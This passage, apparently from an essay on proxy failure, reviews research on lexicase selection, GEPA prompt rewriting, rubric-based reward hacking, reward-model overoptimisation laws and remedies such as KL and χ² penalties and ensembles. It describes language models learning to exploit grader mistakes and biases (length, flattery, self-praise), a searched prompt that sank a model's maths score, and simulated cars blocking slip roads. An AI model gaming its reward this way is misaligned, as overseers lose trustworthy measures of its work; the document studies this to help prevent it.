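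A trick that works on every test has no such limit. A program that looked up the expected answers would survive every round of elimination, so one such program in a population of 500 would be chosen as every parent of the next generation. In tournaments between two programs, it would be chosen only about twice, because most tournaments would not include it. Feedback without a total can therefore spread an exploit faster than feedback with one.

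Lexicase selection also works well for its intended purpose. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) reports that lexicase selection beat tournament selection and other methods on programming problems that Helmuth and Spector published in 2015, and on a second set from 2020.

Some of that advantage may come from variety rather than from the lack of a total score. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, compared tournaments with ε-lexicase at finding formulas that fit data, using 500 programs, 2,000 generations and 30 runs per method. With all the training cases in use, ε-lexicase kept the population more varied and made smaller errors on new data in two of three artificial problems. Both advantages largely disappeared when each generation used a different tenth of the training cases, even though tournament selection still judged each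 program by one average. Changing the cases in this way is similar to John and colleagues' suggestion of changing the proxy from time to time.

Geiger and colleagues don't report any cheating, but they did measure overfitting, which is close to it. A program overfits when it matches quirks of the training cases that don't recur in new data, so its errors are larger on new data than in training. In most of the artificial problems, the gap between the two shrank for both methods when they used a tenth of the cases, which suggests that ε-lexicase had been overfitting too. However, even in the lexicase runs, Geiger and colleagues picked the best program of each generation by its average error on all the training cases. Some of the gap may come from selecting by this single number.

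### Is the expected number of offspring a proxy?

Every program under lexicase selection still has an expected number of offspring, which is its chance of selection multiplied by the number of parents. John and colleagues could call this the scalar, since they treat biological fitness as a number that researchers infer. But they define a proxy as something the regulator uses, and lexicase selection can't rely on this number because it is a result of the selection process. Dolson proves that calculating it is NP-hard, so a fast general method almost certainly doesn't exist.

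A program's chance of selection also depends on its rivals. One Birch program competing with one Ash program has a one in three chance. If a program that passes tests 2 and 3 joins them, the Birch program's chance falls to zero.

The choices can even form a cycle. If lexicase selection compares the three vacuum cleaners two at a time, Alpha beats Beta in two thirds of the comparisons, Beta beats Gamma in two thirds, and Gamma beats Alpha in two thirds. As with the shopper's cycle, no fixed scores can reproduce that pattern.

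If the expected number of offspring counts as a scalar proxy, then every selection process has one. The claim that feedback needs a scalar would then be true by definition and could not explain why some kinds of feedback do more harm than others. Lexicase selection uses a number in each round, the result on one test, but no single number covers all the tests.

### Feedback in words

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that language models can learn more from written feedback than from a score alone. Their method, also called GEPA, rewrites the prompts (written instructions) of an AI system and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Each revision has five steps:

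1. GEPA takes a prompt from a pool of earlier versions and tries it on a few tasks.
2. It collects the model's reasoning, a score and written feedback, such as error messages or a list of criteria that an answer missed.
3. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA tries the new prompt on the same tasks and keeps it only if the average score has improved.
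5. It scores each new prompt that it keeps on a separate set of validation tasks.

When GEPA chooses a prompt to revise, it considers only prompts that have the best score on at least one validation task. It drops any that another prompt dominates, and favours those that lead on more tasks. At the end, it returns the prompt with the highest average score.

GEPA uses written feedback to shape its revisions and scores to choose which ones to keep. Most of its trials are validation trials, which produce scores for selection but no written lessons.

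The combination works well. With the Qwen3 8B model, GEPA averaged 54.9 across six benchmarks, compared with 48.9 for a standard reinforcement learning method and 45.2 for the original prompts. GEPA used about 3,900 trials on average, while the reinforcement learning method used 24,000. Reinforcement learning did better on competition mathematics. Keeping the prompts that scored best on different tasks also helped. On four of the benchmarks, GEPA averaged 61.3, while a version that always revised the prompt with the highest average score reached 54.9.

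The benchmarks themselves were the goal, so these results don't show whether the scores drifted away from any wider goal. In a more useful experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for instructions that made a model fail, on condition that the prompt still stated the task correctly and in full. The search produced a prompt padded with trivia about honey and the Nile, which reduced GPT-5 Mini's success rate on a 2025 mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. Rewriting prompts in response to feedback, which had earlier improved answers, made them worse when the score rewarded failure.

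The fourth step doesn't need a score, though. A person could read the old and new answers and keep the prompt whose answers they preferred. If they always preferred longer answers, the prompts would still drift towards producing them. The person's preferences would have to be consistent, but they wouldn't have to say how much better one answer was. A number could describe those preferences, but the person wouldn't be using it. A real example is the US transplant rules, where doctors changed their choice of device in response to a few ordered tiers rather than a continuous score.

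### Turning written criteria into rewards

Developers who train language models on open-ended questions often start with a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a second model, the grader, says whether an answer meets each criterion. A formula then combines these verdicts:

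reward = (weights of desired features present + weights of undesired features absent) ÷ (sum of all weights)

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming a drug and its dose, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for avoiding a particular false claim. An answer that names the drug but not the dose, doesn't explain when to see a doctor and avoids the false claim should earn 2 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.2. If the grader accepts the drug's name alone, the reward is 0.7. The training algorithm compares the rewards of several answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to write answers like those with above-average rewards.

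Mahmoud and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions. They used either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded some of the answers but played no part in the training. At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit, and calculated what share of them (by weight) all three of the other models rejected:

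| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. If HealthBench fairly measures the quality of medical answers, this is overoptimisation. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in wrongly credited criteria. The weak grader is an older model, but Mahmoud and colleagues note that developers still often choose cheap graders.

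Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the grader had credited an answer that met only part of a requirement, as in the drug example. In about 35%, it had given credit for something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it had accepted something related but too vague or slightly different. These shares barely changed during training. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. The errors arose when the graders read the answers, before the formula produced any reward, and training then made the answers that benefited from them more common.

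Better grading didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. After training with the strong grader on medical questions, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% covered errors or unwanted content. As with happiness and beauty, the model improved on what the proxy measured and, as a result, got worse on what it left out. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by training on better-balanced rubrics, and all of their judges were language models, which may miss the same problems.

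*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why growth in such errors matters. If a grader always overrates answers by the same amount, its scores and those of a better judge rise in parallel. If the gap widens during training, the model is learning to satisfy the grader's preferences. In John and colleagues' terms, a constant gap would be open failure and a widening one closed failure.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the grader's score as the sum of true quality, the grader's biases and random noise. The biases include preferences for long answers, flattery and statements that the answer is good. Unlike the random errors in most of the tail theorems, these biases depend on what the model writes, so training can teach the model to trigger them.

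One remedy is to rewrite the rubric, as a parent adds caveats to a request. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that developers write fixed rubrics without preparing for gaming, and that updates during training address only tricks the model has already used. It proposes simulating the tricks and repairing the rubric before training begins.

Another remedy, which Neth suggested, is to stop in time. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They collected answers that the model wrote when it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference reached its lowest point within 100 training steps of when the panel's score peaked, whereas the weak grader's reward kept rising until almost the end of training.

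In this kind of training, the grader judges an answer against criteria that people wrote in words, and the number is calculated afterwards. The grader can therefore misread an answer before there is a total. But the training algorithm acts only on the reward, so each misreading affects the model's later answers through the reward, as John and colleagues would expect. The experiments don't show that a total was necessary, because they varied the grader and not the form of the feedback. A direct test would keep the criteria and grader the same, select answers by weighted sum in one group and by lexicase selection in another, and compare how quickly wrongly credited criteria accumulate.

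### Judgements that agents cannot predict

David Haig, an evolutionary biologist who also commented on the article, focuses on how much agents know about a proxy in advance. When he marks work, he finds that less able students want detailed rubrics and a justification for every grade, while he wants to keep his freedom of judgement. He argues that clear criteria encourage people to do only what the criteria require, and that people may aim higher if they don't know how they will be judged. John and colleagues accept that hard-to-read criteria may make a system more resistant to proxy failure.

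Suppose a student has ten hours to study five topics, and that knowledge of a topic equals the square root of the hours spent on it. If the teacher announces that the exam will cover only the first topic, the student spends all ten hours on it and gets a mark of 3.2. If the teacher instead picks the topic at random on the day of the exam, a student who wants the highest average mark spends two hours on each topic and gets 1.4 whichever one is picked. The mark is lower, but the student's total knowledge across the five topics is 7.1 instead of 3.2. Both exams produce a single number, and they differ only in whether the student can predict what it will measure.

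This protection weakens when agents receive feedback many times. During training, Mahmoud and colleagues' model wrote its answers without seeing the rubrics, but repeated rewards still adapted it to the grader's mistakes. Natural selection doesn't require advance knowledge either, as the newborn marsupials' forearms show. Haig's argument fits people who face a judgement only once or a few times, as in an exam or a job interview. Even then, hiding the criteria doesn't help against a trick that works on all of them. Haig observes that a less capable candidate may get a job by giving a more convincing impression of the qualities the employer wants.

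Unpredictable judgement also makes regulators less accountable. A teacher who doesn't have to explain a grade can favour some students for irrelevant reasons, and the others have little basis for a complaint. Haig describes this as a conflict between two risks of corruption, because clearer criteria make it easier for agents to cheat and harder for regulators to be unfair. He says the two can also combine when administrators judge lecturers by student evaluations. Students give better evaluations to lecturers who give them better grades, so both sides gain from generous marking. A teacher could keep the criteria secret until after the exam and then publish the reasons for each grade. Students could then challenge unfair decisions, but the following year's students would know roughly what to expect.

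## Do single-number models predict measured failures?

John and colleagues argue that the mathematics is a good reason to restrict proxies to single numbers. If so, it should predict how real proxies fail. Since 2022, computer scientists have tested such predictions by optimising one score while tracking a second score that represents the goal. Some of the predictions have been quite accurate in these set-ups.

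### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, the neural networks that score a language model's answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Measuring how far a language model trained on the reward model's scores departs from what people want would require many human judgements, which are expensive.

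Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, which picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used most of these choices to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A small model's score was the proxy, and the gold model's score stood in for the goal.

They optimised the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers to a question, and the answer with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

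- **Best-of-*n*:** *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- **Reinforcement learning:** *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. The original model's gold score is set at zero. Researchers must estimate *α* and *β* from data, separately for each method. Roughly, *α* controls the early gains and *β* the later decline.

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, where the gold score is *α*²/4*β*. With the made-up values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2:

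| Answers per question (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after trying at most 1,000 answers per question, and it accurately predicted the results when they went up to 60,000. This was a demanding test because, on the curve in the table, someone who stopped at 1,000 answers would have seen only a slight dip, whereas a third of the gain is lost by 60,000. They could also predict the peak for proxies of different sizes, because *α* and *β* changed smoothly with size. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so the gold score fell less.

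Other predictions went less well. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, even though it was the number they were optimising. The amount of training data had a less regular effect than the reward model's size. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it probably doesn't hold for very small changes. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach its peak, so a developer can't use a limit measured with one method for the other.

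In the simplest statistical model, true value and error are independent and normally distributed, so stricter selection always helps. Gao and colleagues point out that their falling curves rule this model out. They think the main cause of the decline is that optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to associate length with quality will keep rewarding longer answers after extra length stops helping.

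These results only partly answer Maier and colleagues, who doubt that developers can find the point where a proxy fails in advance. Gao and colleagues did predict where some curves would peak, but only because they had many gold scores from the same set-up. A developer who needs a proxy usually lacks those scores.

### Replications and newer laws

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the general pattern with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of answers, with no separate reward model. That paper measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates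 with about half the error of a quadratic curve. *RePO* (2025) reports a good fit for another method of this type, using a different measure of distance from the starting point.

These methods complicate the dispute about numbers, because they don't train the language model to maximise a reward model's scores. John and colleagues could reply that the proxy is implicit, since researchers can calculate a reward for each answer from the probabilities the language model gives it.

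A more recent law fills the gap that Gao and colleagues left over training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a model in which the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of 10 such draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. A data set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* answers, so it can't help anyone do better than the best of 2*M* draws. Limiting the KL divergence to *K* imposes a similar ceiling. The largest achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

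√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*).

The gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, *M*. If it were exactly proportional to √log *M*, doubling it would require raising *M* to the fourth power, from 600 to about 130 billion. The formula also implies that a developer should increase the limit *K* in line with log *M*. A smaller limit wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

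Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. A curve based on √log *M* accounted for 97–99% of the variation in peak gold score when all the labels were correct, and about 95–96% when random noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log *M* fitted about equally well, so its results don't confirm the square root.

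The new law has a derivation, whereas Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying different curves. But the law covers only the height of the peak, not the fall that follows. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model on the proxy, which they leave to future work.

### How often the goal falls

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes Gao and colleagues' result as proof of Goodhart's law. That goes too far, because an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true score fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues, who identified four patterns when a proxy selects among a model's answers. The true score can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

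Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the rise and fall occurs in small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They gave each world a true reward and a second random reward, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. As they increased the optimisation pressure on the proxies, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This shows that a fall is common but not inevitable, though the percentage depends on which worlds and rewards they sampled and isn't an estimate for schools or language models.

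Their explanation is geometric. Imagine a cleaning robot that can do up to six jobs a day. If it vacuums *x* times and mops *y* times, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, but the proxy is 2*x* + *y*. The robot starts with two rounds of vacuuming and one of mopping, and always changes its routine in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

| Vacuuming (*x*) | Mopping (*y*) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
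| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

At first the robot has time to do more mopping and more vacuuming, and the proxy and true value rise together. Once it reaches six jobs, it can raise the proxy only by replacing mopping with vacuuming, which lowers true value. The trade-off theorem about omitted features doesn't cover this case, because the proxy counts both kinds of job and only gets their weights wrong. Neth mentions wrongly weighted proxies as a separate kind.

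In Karwowski and colleagues' general version, the space of possible routines has many flat faces and corners. Each time the optimiser reaches a new face, it has to change direction, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. This is less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is smaller.

The same geometry gives a stopping rule. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most *θ*, the optimiser should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin *θ* times its maximum possible rate. In the example, the angle is about 37 degrees and the maximum rate is about 2.24, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24, or about 1.34. The robot gains at the maximum rate until it reaches six jobs. After that the rate would be only 0.71, so it stops at four rounds of vacuuming and two of mopping, before any harm occurs.

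When Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule, it prevented every fall but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because the true reward might lie at the same angle on the other side of the proxy. Suppose mopping slightly damages the floor, and the true value is 2.2*x* − 0.4*y*. Continuing from (4, 2) to (6, 0) would raise the true value from 8 to 13.2, but the rule stops the robot at the same place. The regulator also has to know a safe upper limit for the angle, and if the limit is too low, the protection can fail completely.

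### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A model of failure should also help to predict which remedies work. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) begins with how designers choose proxies. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times, so a designer might reward self-driving cars for raising the average speed. In a simulation, the cars learned to block the slip roads onto a motorway, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left drivers on the slip roads waiting indefinitely.

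Laidlaw and colleagues call something a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as normal human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. This test is stricter than checking whether the true reward has fallen from a peak, since it can fall far below its peak and still be higher than under the base policy.

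They prove that if the correlation is *r*, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/*r*) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)),

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The *χ*² divergence measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the old one. With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a *χ*² of 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the policy had to move further for the same proxy gain, so that *χ*² was 4, the guaranteed change would be −0.25, and true reward might have fallen.

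The formula suggests penalising a large *χ*² during training. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in five environments, four of them simulations and the fifth a language model. The table gives the true reward in each, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best *χ*² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
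| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy did worse than the base policy every time without a penalty and better every time with one, although in the pandemic simulation it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. These results are weak evidence of how often proxies fail, because several of the environments were already known examples of reward hacking. The fourth column also shows results for the best of several penalty strengths, and a regulator who couldn't observe the true reward would have trouble identifying the best one.

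In the insulin simulation, penalising changes in the situations the patient reached improved on the base policy, but penalising changes in individual decisions did not. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's individual decisions, but over time the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range.

### Several reward models at once

Coste and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' proposal to use several proxies. They trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting points, and compared three ways of combining the scores. One was the average. Another was the lowest score, and the third was the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Here is how these might work with three reward models and a penalty of half the variance:

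| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 5, 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average favours answer A, which may owe its 8 to one model's mistake. The two cautious methods favour B.

In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation with either cautious method, even after deliberately mislabelling 25% of the training pairs. The plain average did overoptimise with the mislabelled pairs. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. Eliminating it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

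This supports using several proxies, but it doesn't show that they should stay separate, because all three methods produce one number before anything is selected or trained, as John and colleagues would expect. The protection also depends on the models making different mistakes. Five models that learn from the same data may all overrate the same kind of answer, and then even the lowest score will be too high. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Training several large reward models also takes extra memory and computing power, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out.

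### When the goal is a number by construction

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a score to represent the goal. This makes the failures measurable, but the score may itself be a poor guide to what people want. One of Gao and colleagues' sample questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was the correct one, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Under heavier optimisation, the best of 30,000 answers by proxy score was a description of a pothole, which had a higher gold score of 0.55.

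Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train their language model on the "true" reward, because they had found that strong enough optimisation could exploit that reward too. The goal in their language model experiments is therefore another proxy, though a better one. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so results from this setting might not carry over to human judges. They also say that their curves leave out any gap between the labels people give and what people intend. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

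Even when a score ranks answers correctly, its scale can affect whether the goal seems to have fallen. Suppose a language model answers two questions, and both answers are worth 5. After optimisation, one is worth 1 and the other 10, so the average has risen from 5 to 5.5. If we instead score each answer by the square root of its value, the order of the answers stays the same, but the average falls from 2.24 to 2.08. If we ask only which version of each answer is better, the old and new models win once each. Choosing a scale for the goal therefore also means deciding how much a very good answer can make up for a bad one. The pattern doesn't seem to depend entirely on that choice, since the formula from the gold scores also fitted GPT-4's win rates, which come from judgements of which answer is better.

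Some goals can't be plotted on such a curve. Optimisation might make a doctor's letters more thorough but less kind, and a hospital might have no view on how much kindness it would give up for more thoroughness. Neither the old letters nor the new ones would then be better overall, so there would be no peak to find. Researchers could still track each quality separately, as Mahmoud and colleagues did when completeness rose and conciseness fell. Part of the theory also still applies, because Neth's conditions for harm need only a ranking of outcomes. The fitted formulas no longer apply, since *α* and *β* are meaningful only if the distances between gold scores are meaningful.

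The evidence from human judges is less systematic. Gao and colleagues write that researchers had often observed overoptimisation in systems trained on human preferences, but had not measured it carefully because of the cost. *RePO* cites a 2023 user study by Dubois and colleagues as an empirical investigation of the effect, whereas Coste and colleagues count the same study among anecdotal reports. Coste and colleagues also say that human annotators usually agree 60–75% of the time. Repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment with human judges would therefore require many judgements at each level of optimisation, and a decision about whose judgement counts as the goal when the judges disagree.
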